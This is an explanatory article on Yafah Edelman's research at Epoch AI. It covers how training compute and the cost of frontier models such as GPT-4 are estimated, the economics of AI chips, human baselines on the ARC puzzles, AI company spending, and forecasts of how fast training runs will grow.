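# Yafah Edelman on AI training compute, costs and the pace of progress

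## Who is Yafah Edelman, and how is training compute estimated?

Yafah Edelman is a researcher who measures the chips, money, electricity and data that go into building artificial intelligence (AI) and, more recently, how widely people use it. She works at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, and has forecast AI progress up to 2040 with its director, Jaime Sevilla. Much of this work starts from training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that a developer's computers perform to produce a model.

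Sevilla introduced Edelman as "our new head of data and analysis" in a conversation that Epoch AI published in September 2025. The biography beside the recording gives her title as "head of data and trends", as does MATS's *Yafah Edelman*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers. By late 2026 she had become Chief Strategy Officer, according to Epoch AI's *Yafah Edelman*. It is less clear when she joined, since "new" may refer to the post and not to her arrival. She probably wrote her 2023 report on frontier models (models that rival the best in existence when they come out) before joining, since she thanks Sevilla in it alongside advisers from Google, Meta and elsewhere, and cites Epoch's figures as other people's work.

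She wrote that report alone, and in it she estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars. At Epoch she mostly works with others. Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements* for its data-centre research list her among the people who collected the data, as do You and Somala in their documentation of Epoch's database of AI companies. Her 2026 publications, written with colleagues, include polls of American adults, analyses of company finances, and a cybersecurity study in which an AI model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

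Epoch AI was founded in 2022. Sevilla explains in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that its mission is to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. It does this largely by collecting and publishing data. Most of its money comes from grants and donations. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $6.9 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in April 2023 and another $4.1 million a year later. Epoch AI's *Support us* discloses that it also has contracts with government agencies and large AI companies, including Google, so some of its income comes from firms whose activity it measures.

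Epoch tracks training compute because it correlates with ability. Within one developer's family of models, scores on standard tests rise fairly predictably with compute. The correlation is weaker across different developers' models. Compute also connects a model to physical things that outsiders can sometimes count, such as chips and power lines. Edelman gave more practical reasons in 2023: officials who restrict chip exports need to know how developers use the chips, and forecasters need to know which input is likely to run short.

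### Counting operations and counting chips

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Few leading developers now publish a total for their models, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch's database of models, describes two main methods.

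One method counts the operations from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then requires a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. Together:

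training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer trains on the same data several times, the result must be multiplied by the number of passes. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

Epoch works through an example from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adding up the layers gives about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP for a forward pass on one token. Training covered 7.5 billion tokens, so the total, with the backward pass, is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula with all 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is more than a third too high, because about 62 million of those parameters are in tables that the model looks up without multiplying anything. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18.

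The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

The manufacturer states a chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves, and it is always well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs. For example, OpenAI reported that training its 2020 image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. That comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 30%, or 1.35 × 10^22 at 50%.

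Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. It often has to use the hardware method for the leading commercial models, since their developers tend to keep parameter and token counts secret. Where the hardware is unclear too, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores and known compute of other models, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. Researchers studying how compute affects test scores have to exclude these estimates to avoid circular reasoning.

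### The example of GPT-4

GPT-4 shows how the hardware method works when the developer has disclosed almost nothing. In her 2023 report Edelman assumed 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a type of GPU (the kind of chip on which most large models train), running for about 90 days. Each A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format then common in training. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

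25,000 × (312 × 10^12) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is the most the chips could have done, running continuously at full speed. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about one third. Edelman calculated that 250,000 PlayStation 5 consoles would need three months to do the same amount of arithmetic.

The peak speed comes from a public specification, but the type and number of chips and the length of the run come from leaks and secondhand reporting, chiefly by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis. A utilisation of one third is within the normal range, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch derived its own total from secondhand reports about the same hardware and training time. If the leaks were wrong, both sides of the comparison would be wrong.

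Epoch AI therefore gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, its lowest grade of confidence, which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that range runs from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Very little of this uncertainty comes from utilisation, since raising it from 30% to 50% only moves the estimate from 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Nearly all of it comes from the leaked inputs. Counting operations offers a partial check. SemiAnalysis also reported that GPT-4 trained on 13 trillion tokens, and for the two methods to agree, the model must have used about 260 billion parameters on each token.

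Edelman also argued in a section of the 2023 report that a FLOP is no longer a very well-defined unit. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, and developers have learned to train with shorter and shorter ones. The A100 can do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. If OpenAI had been able to train GPT-4 that way, the theoretical maximum would double and the implied utilisation would halve to one sixth. She wrote that on the best hardware, the fastest operations for training could be up to 30 times faster than traditional 32-bit arithmetic. When a reader queried this, she agreed that the figure included the gain from specialised circuits as well as from shorter numbers. Epoch does not correct for number format in its database, so two models with equal FLOP counts may have had rather different amounts of useful work put into them.

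### Her writing on LessWrong

Edelman published the report on LessWrong, an online forum where many researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend) discuss their work. In another post there, a short one called *Against Deep Ideas*, she argues that these researchers are too drawn to ideas that seem profound when they choose projects. If two projects are equally promising but one sounds deep and the other dull, people will talk about the deep one more, so it will attract more effort than it deserves. She advises being more sceptical of a proposal that sounds insightful than of one that sounds incremental.

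Even if alignment requires a profound idea, she says, any particular one will very probably fail, so researchers should try many instead of concentrating on a few. Two research programmes worry her. One is natural abstractions, the hypothesis that different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. The other is heuristic arguments, an attempt to explain the behaviour of neural networks with formal reasoning that falls short of proof. In her view, people had put a lot of thought into both without clear successes, and neither programme had a good way to check its progress against anything external. She asks people to notice when they are choosing such work because it fascinates them, without estimating its impact, but she does not ask them to abandon it.

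The sharpest reply came from a commenter who asked why this should count as a bias. The commenter argued that ideas that seem deep usually touch on something general and important, so preferring them might be reasonable. The commenter did grant a weaker point, the optimiser's curse, which is that the option that looks best on an imperfect measure tends to disappoint. But that is a reason to pursue a wider range of ideas, not to ignore depth. In replies collected in *All of YafahEdelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman said that she was comparing ideas that differed only in how deep they seemed, and that intuition had a poor record of picking successful ones. Her case rests heavily on that record, and she admitted that she had no empirical analysis of it.

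Other readers pressed her on what "deep" meant. One suggested separating deep ideas, which have many implications, from profound ones, which overturn something in a person's view of the world. She agreed that the distinction mattered. She also listed some areas she wanted to see more of, including machine learning theory and cryptographic work on obfuscation. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that these sounded pretty deep too, and that she really seemed to object to the particular kind of ideas popular on the site. His point is fair, but her complaint about missing external checks still holds, because it applies whether or not an idea sounds deep.

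In 2024 she asked for a check of this kind on a common claim about AI. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a mid-2024 LessWrong post, cited the poor scores of language models on these puzzles, "which are reasonably easy for smart humans". Edelman replied that there was no strong evidence that the puzzles were this easy. She wrote that there was only a claim that two people chosen by the designers had solved every puzzle, and she found it "entirely plausible" that the best AI score was close to the human median.

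She later corrected herself, because a human baseline did exist for another part of the collection. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had averaged 84% on a sample of the training puzzles. (She called this the test set in her correction.) Her objection still held for the evaluation puzzles, which are harder. Ryan Greenblatt noted the same gap in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* in June 2024. The two original testers scored 97% and 98% and together solved every puzzle, according to an ARC Prize report quoted in *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*.

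LeGris, Vong and colleagues published the missing measurement in *H-ARC* in September 2024. They gave 1,729 online workers five random puzzles each, with three attempts at every puzzle. On average, the workers solved 76.2% of the puzzles they tried from the training set and 64.2% of those from the public evaluation set. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles. So nearly all the puzzles were solvable, but an ordinary person failed many of them, and Edelman had been right to doubt that anyone knew how many. Her guess about the median looks less accurate. With two attempts, people averaged about 60% on the evaluation set, compared with 42% for the best AI method in the comparison.

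That lead did not last. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a separate set of ARC puzzles, and 88% with far more computation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best models exceeded 96% by March 2026.

The question of which humans to compare AI systems with came up again with the harder second version of the test. Its leaderboard lists the human score as 100% because at least two testers solved each puzzle. The average person did much worse. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives a mean of 60% in tests with over 400 participants, and *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* calculates 53% or lower for the puzzles on which AI systems compete. Google's Gemini Deep Think has since scored 85%. For the third version, which consists of interactive games without instructions, the organisers tested 458 members of the public. All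 ten people who played one of the published games beat it, but only two of fourteen beat another. ARC Prize announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it would now score AI systems against the median player on each level instead of the second-best.

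## What does a frontier model cost, and where does the money go?

When Edelman put the cost of GPT-4 at about half a billion dollars in her 2023 report, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis had estimated $40 million and $63 million. The gap was mostly about what to count. They had priced the rental of the chips for the final training run, while Edelman wanted all the money a company has to spend to create a frontier model:

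cost = purchase price of the hardware + operating expenses while the company creates the model

Hardware means every chip, server and cable the training run needs, counted at full price even though most of it will still work afterwards. Operating expenses are mainly salaries, electricity and maintenance. Edelman thought one year was a good upper limit for the period they cover.

### The GPT-4 estimate

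Edelman preferred to start from reports of what companies had spent or raised. According to a leaked budget, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other things. Anthropic had reportedly told investors that its next model would cost $1 billion to train and use roughly as much computation as GPT-4. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had risen from under $1 billion to over $3.5 billion in three years. Edelman based her GPT-4 estimate on these figures, and expected the next frontier models to cost around a billion dollars.

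She then checked this against the price of the hardware. 25,000 A100 chips at about $15,000 each cost $375 million. She estimated that chips make up 70% of the hardware cost, so the total is about $535 million ($375 million ÷ 0.7).

The 70% is a rough figure. SemiAnalysis had published a price breakdown for a server with eight H100s, the A100's successor. Without Nvidia's markup on the server, the chips made up 86% of its price. Edelman then applied a rule of thumb that the network between servers accounts for 20% of the cost of a cluster (a large set of chips wired together for one training run), which lowers the chips' share to 69%. She considered anything from 50% to 85% plausible, which would put the cost of GPT-4's hardware between about $440 million and $750 million.

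The match with OpenAI's budget could be a coincidence, because it compares a purchase price with a year's spending. The $416 million covered computing and data for everything OpenAI did that year, and OpenAI rented its computers from Microsoft.

Edelman also used the budget to split the cost into 80% hardware, 18% staff and 2% power. She ignored the "other" category. She also left out data, because she had seen no sign that OpenAI paid much for it before GPT-4. One reader guessed that licences and data preparation could add 20–100% to her total. She replied that even hundreds of thousands of hours of cheap labour would probably cost less than $1 million. She assumed that power cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, running 25,000 A100s for a year at 500 watts each costs about $5.5 million, or 1% of the total, before counting cooling and other equipment.

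### Renting, buying and reusing chips

A rental bill of $60 million for 25,000 chips over 90 days works out at about $1.10 per chip per hour. Edelman objected that providers only offer such prices to customers who sign up for several years, much longer than the training run. She compared these contracts to mortgages, because by the end the customer has paid for most of the hardware's useful life and the provider is left with little of value. The arithmetic supports her objection, since at $1.10 an hour a provider would need more than two years of continuous rental to recover the $21,400 that her estimate implies for each chip and its share of the other hardware.

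Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing show that compute is still cheaper under long contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But the long contracts are hard to leave. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. By November, its purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

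A commenter on the 2023 report agreed that purchase prices were a reasonable basis for the estimate, but pointed out that OpenAI used its chips for more than one training run. Edelman's total was about seven times the cost of the final run. The commenter could believe two or three times, but not that testing accounted for all the rest. If OpenAI kept the chips for 18 months and spent six on testing, three on training GPT-4 and nine on inference (running the finished model to answer users), then only half of the $375 million, or $188 million, should count towards creating GPT-4.

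Edelman replied that it depends on what the figure is for. She wanted to know how much capital a newcomer would need, how much a lab had probably spent, how large a model anyone could afford to build, and how much a company was betting on AI becoming profitable. She said that subtracting the hardware's resale value would be difficult in such a fast-changing market. It would also understate how much the company was risking, because used chips will be worth little if AI models turn out to be unprofitable. Still, she said that not subtracting it was probably the decision she was "least confident in".

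Another commenter, who had managed large cloud budgets, partly agreed with her, saying that a company can seldom allocate its chips as neatly as in the 18-month example. It may have to repeat part of the training, and if it sells its old chips, it cannot count on buying new ones when it wants them. Users' demand also varies too much to keep every chip busy.

The objection is right about what GPT-4 alone used up. It also makes Edelman's figure a weaker measure of what a company risks on one model, since the company can reuse its chips for the next. Her figure is better suited to estimating how much capital a newcomer needs. But later estimates weaken the doubt about testing. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies.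 These figures cover all of a company's research, so they don't measure how much testing GPT-4 needed, but a ratio of seven to one no longer seems extreme.

### The amortised cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, calculated the amortised cost instead, which is only the part of the hardware's price that a training run uses up. They assumed that hardware loses value as better chips come out, keeping about 72% of its value after one year. In simplified form:

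amortised cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

They then added the cost of electricity. They estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, but that amortised hardware and energy cost only $40 million. A rough calculation explains the difference. The A100 had been on sale for about two years when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so hardware that cost $800 million new would have been worth about $420 million. It would have lost about $33 million more over 90 days.

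Their purchase price is also well above Edelman's $535 million, mainly because they allow more for equipment other than chips. They multiply the price of an A100 by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 for the network. This makes the chips about 49% of the hardware cost, just below Edelman's range. Applied to Edelman's 25,000 chips at $15,000 each, these multipliers give $766 million.

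Cottier and colleagues, who thank Edelman for feedback, consider amortised cost more relevant to the economics of training and running models over a long period, and purchase cost more relevant to financial risk and the capital a developer needs to enter the field. Most of the questions Edelman listed are about financial risk or capital needs.

All three measures of cost grew at similar rates. The amortised cost of frontier models, meaning those among the ten that had used the most training compute when they were released, grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Purchase costs and cloud rental costs both grew 2.5 times a year. If the amortised trend continued from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

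It matters much more for the share that goes to staff. Cottier and colleagues examined the whole development of four models, including experiments, and found that R&D staff accounted for 29–49% of the amortised cost when they included pay in company shares. Edelman's figure was 18%. Part of the gap is due to the accounting. OpenAI's $89 million staff budget is small next to half a billion dollars of hardware, but it is about the same as the $90 million of amortised hardware that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4's development. (The budget covered everyone at OpenAI, including people who did not work on GPT-4.)

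### Why AI chips are expensive

Edelman argued that AI chips are expensive mainly because of their memory and their ability to communicate, and that arithmetic speed explains little of the price. She compared the A100 and H100 with the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming chip:

| | A100 | H100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $15,000 | $24,000 | $1,599 |
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 624 | 1,979 | 661 |
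| Price per trillion operations per second | $24.04 | $12.13 | $2.42 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 24 GB |
| Speed of reading and writing memory | 2.04 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.08 TB/s |
| Speed of exchanging data with other chips | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| Power | 500 W | 700 W | 450 W |

The gaming chip does slightly more arithmetic per second than the A100 for about a tenth of the price. But it has less than a third of the memory, and it exchanges data with other chips about nine times more slowly.

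Developers have to spread a frontier model over many chips. They place different layers on different chips, and sometimes split a single layer, so the chips must constantly exchange results. They also have groups of chips work on different portions of the data and combine the results before each update to the model. Edelman estimated that GPT-4's chips exchanged about 19 billion terabytes during training, more than five times a forecast of all consumer internet traffic in 2022. This estimate relies on her guess that the chips used about half of their communication capacity. The chips' memory is expensive because it is fast. Ordinary computer memory would have cost only $164 for 80 GB.

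A commenter thought the price gap was mostly price discrimination, with Nvidia charging data centres more because they can pay more. Nvidia had little competition, and its software licence restricted how data centres could use gaming chips. Edelman agreed that the markup was probably very high, but doubted that a licence would stop a company with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. She added that Google's competing chip, the TPU v4, cost about as much per hour as an A100.

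She then tried to remove the markup from the comparison. If 80% of the H100's price and 40% of the gaming chip's price are profit, they cost about $4,800 and $960 to make. The H100 would then be five times as expensive to make but only three times as fast. Removing the markup would therefore reduce its cost per unit of arithmetic from five times the gaming chip's to 1.7 times.

She chose those margins to favour the commenter. At the other end of her guesses, with margins of 75% and 50%, the H100 costs 2.5 times as much to make per unit of arithmetic, so her numbers can't show whether markup or manufacturing matters more. Cottier and colleagues later estimated that an H100 costs about $5,300 to manufacture, which fits her guess about Nvidia's margin and confirms that the markup is large. Memory and communication may still explain why customers pay it.

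More recent data support her on memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-speed memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. These figures cover only component costs, so they don't show how much of a chip's final price is markup.

### Her case against FLOP

The number of operations in a training run is a poor guide to its cost if arithmetic speed explains so little of a chip's price. By Edelman's figures, the same arithmetic costs ten times as much on an A100 as on a gaming chip. She gave two reasons to be wary of FLOP as a measure: this difference in cost, and how much operations differ from each other.

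Edelman's 30-fold figure for the gain in speed, whose explanation she corrected after a reader's query, came from the H100. That chip does 66.9 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. Its specialised tensor cores reach 494.7 trillion with numbers in a 32-bit format. The tensor cores therefore account for a gain of about 7.4 times, and the shorter numbers for a further gain of 4 times. Even with the corrected explanation, anyone who counts FLOP still has to say which kind of operation they mean.

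This is awkward for regulators. American export rules adjusted for the length of the numbers by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. As Edelman understood the rules, in practice they treated all the operations used in training alike. She said companies trying to get around the rules had focused on a separate limit on communication speed. The operations useful for training can also change quickly. As recently as 2022, nobody had publicly shown how to train a model the size of GPT-3 with traditional 16-bit numbers, and a year later researchers were making progress with 8-bit ones.

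She considered some alternatives: the number of transistors multiplied by the hours they run, the energy used, or the number of single-bit logical operations. All have long historical records, which would help forecasters, but researchers would still need to account separately for chips becoming more specialised. She was not fully satisfied with any of them.

According to a recent comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. This suggests that measuring arithmetic alone can miss a lot about the capacity to run models, though FLOP may be a better measure for training them.

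### What AI companies spend now

In February 2026 Edelman returned to this question with Luke Emberson, a colleague at Epoch AI, this time looking at whole companies (Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai). They concluded that compute for R&D and inference made up 54–62% of costs, and staff less than 25%.

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from the detailed accounts that both published when they first sold shares to the public in January 2026. Those for Anthropic come from reporting by the news site The Information. Anthropic had projected revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025 and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which suggests expenses of $9.7 billion. It had reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training. Its gross margin was 40%, so the estimate treats the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference. Epoch AI calls the Anthropic estimates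 "somewhat speculative".

These figures put compute at 70% of Anthropic's expenses, above the range in the headline. Only the Chinese companies support the claim about staff, with shares of 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, because Emberson and Edelman could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending. They left out OpenAI because reports of its finances were less clear, but thought compute was its largest expense too, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

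Anthropic's own accounts have since become available. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) covers the next three months. The table compares these accounts with the February estimates. The percentages are calculated from the reported amounts, and Anthropic's accounts combine compute with infrastructure.

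| Company and period | Operating expenses | Compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | $180 million | 57% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | $192 million | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2025, February estimate | $9.7 billion | $6.8 billion | 70% |
| Anthropic, 2025, accounts | $12.65 billion | $7.33 billion | 58% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $17.0 billion | $8.9 billion | 53% |
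| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.5 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 57% |

The estimate of Anthropic's compute spending was only about 7% too low. The estimate of its other costs was much further off, at $2.9 billion when the actual figure was $5.3 billion. One likely reason is that the reported loss left out some expenses, such as depreciation. The main conclusion holds up well, because compute has remained a little over half of Anthropic's expenses even though the company now spends more in a quarter than it did in all of 2025.

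Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than its expenses, which were almost three times revenue in 2025 but only about 3% higher than revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. It estimates that this spending is roughly quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling.

Building the capacity still accounts for most of the cost of AI computing. Epoch estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. This supports Edelman's view that running costs are small compared with the purchase price. But servers account for only 60% of the total cost of owning such a data centre, and her 2023 estimate left out the buildings, cooling and power equipment that make up much of the rest.

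## What limits the growth of training runs?

The compute used to train leading AI models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the conversation Epoch AI published in September 2025, Edelman said that growth had probably already fallen below a factor of 5 a year and would slow to between 2.5 and 3. Part of the growth had come from lengthening training runs, and she thought companies had little reason to lengthen them further. She did not base her forecast on a shortage of money or chips.

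### How long a run can last

Edelman considered three to six months a reasonable length for a training run. A company that waits before starting a run gets better chips and training methods. It can use its existing chips for other work in the meantime and then train faster. Edelman also thought companies needed time for the work that follows pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training then makes the model more capable or useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The company must then turn the model into a product. Edelman argued that in a fast market, nobody wants to wait six months before starting this later work.

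Epoch AI has split the growth since 2018 into three parts. Each year chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long:

1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 3.6

Epoch's direct estimate of the growth in training compute is 4.2 times a year, which is higher than 3.6 because Epoch does not know all three parts for every model. Dividing by 1.53 to remove the effect of longer runs reduces 3.6 to 2.4 and 4.2 to 2.7, so Edelman's range is about right for the growth that Epoch measured. The range is a little low if growth was really 5 times a year, because the same division then gives 3.3. Rising utilisation may also have added a little to growth, but Epoch had utilisation figures for only 22 models.

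Epoch AI has also estimated when a longer run stops paying. Suppose a company wants a model by a fixed date. A longer run has to start earlier, with older methods and worse chips. Epoch assumes that methods improve 3 times a year and that the performance of chips for the same money improves 1.35 times, which makes 4.05 times together. In simplified form, the useful training from a run of L years is proportional to:

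L ÷ 4.05^L

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch's estimate of 8.6 months (uncertainty range 6.1 to 14.2). By the same formula, a six-month run achieves 94% of the maximum, so a company in a hurry gives up little by stopping then, while a three-month run achieves 67%.

Epoch expected runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though it could be anytime between August 2025 and September 2029. Edelman expected the slowdown sooner because she also counted the time product work takes. She added that the slowdown might take another year or so to show, since a model often comes out long after its training begins.

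Sevilla objected that companies were building giant clusters to train giant models. His example was the Memphis cluster of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he believed xAI had used almost entirely to train its Grok models. Edelman replied that Grok 3 had trained on about 80,000 GPUs when the cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000. She added that Grok 4 was Grok 3 with more reinforcement learning, and that the additional training had taken less compute than Grok 3 had. Sevilla said this moved him slightly toward her view.

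Later data from Epoch AI fit her figures for the cluster, showing a capacity of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. But the example is also consistent with Sevilla's point, because 80,000 GPUs is most of a 100,000-GPU cluster. Edelman accepted that companies could keep up growth of 5 times a year for at least a couple of years if they devoted whole clusters to single runs, but she didn't expect them to.

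### GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6

Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used around 100 times more training compute than the last. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in what post-training could achieve.

Until recently, developers typically used 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million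 of post-training.

OpenAI had new methods for training a better model with less compute, but according to Epoch, it lacked the time to apply them to GPT-4.5. The methods need a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and they need high-quality tasks that people must first design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said that OpenAI probably found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster.

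OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so the comparison uses Epoch's estimates and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Post-training was cheap to expand only because it used so little compute. By one estimate, developers could increase that compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and each further increase would then add substantially to the total cost.

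The prediction was right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that there are plans to bring 400,000 online. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for the training.

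That is about 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier, so training compute grew 3.1 times a year. Growth of 5 times a year would have produced a run of about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Measured from Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP, growth was at most 4.4 times a year. These numbers fit Edelman's forecast, but they depend on one secondhand figure for one company, and another developer may have trained something larger.

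Edelman's view that training runs would stop getting longer is also consistent with estimates for newer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which OpenAI used, do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. At a utilisation of one third, 100,000 Blackwell chips would need about 70 days to perform 10^27 operations, or 140 days with 16-bit numbers, compared with the roughly 90 days GPT-4 took.

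The case for using only part of a cluster is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that the Texas site had the equivalent of 250,000 H100s from December 2025 and 510,000 from late May 2026. A run on just over 100,000 Blackwell chips would have used the whole site before the late May expansion, but only half of it afterwards. If OpenAI trained Astra in the first months of 2026, it used the whole cluster, as Sevilla predicted.

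### Will training data run out?

Larger runs usually need more data. In 2023 Edelman's best guess was that data would not "meaningfully run out". Most of the experts she consulted did not expect a major bottleneck either, though their opinions varied. She listed several ways around a shortage:

- Companies hold private data that language models have not trained on. She expected controversy if anyone used it, and noted Google's interest in removing private information from a model after training.
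- Models can learn from images and other media as well as text, as GPT-4 already did.
- Developers can remove accidental duplicates and train on the rest more than once. Fewer than 7.5 trillion of GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens were reportedly unique.
- Reinforcement learning produces new data when a model plays games or attempts other challenges. Gato, a model from Google DeepMind, learned partly from such data.
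- Models can correct their own work and learn from the corrections. Anthropic had used this in Constitutional AI, where a model revises its answers according to written principles.

Edelman thought running out of fresh human text might slow progress rather than stop it, since the alternatives might not work as well. But she thought reinforcement learning and self-correction could also turn out better than ordinary data once models were good enough to benefit from them.

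Epoch's researchers were more worried about running out of text. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they projected that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality data, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites a Stanford figure that training datasets for language models double about every eight months. At that rate, GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in about three years, reaching the limit in early 2026, which matches the early end of Epoch's range.

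Developers may have needed much less text. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to expand the model and the dataset in equal proportion. Under that rule, a run with 50 times GPT-4's compute would need about seven times its data, or 92 trillion tokens, which is less than a third of the stock. A run of 10^29 FLOP, the size that Edelman and Sevilla discuss for 2030, would need about 900 trillion tokens. So the text could have lasted until now and still run short within a few years.

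Reinforcement learning has the best evidence of any way around a shortage, because it allowed OpenAI to improve on GPT-4.5 with less compute. But it needs environments, meaning tasks with some way of scoring the result, which people have to build and which are also in short supply. Epoch AI lists both these environments and high-quality pre-training data among the things that could still hold back training.

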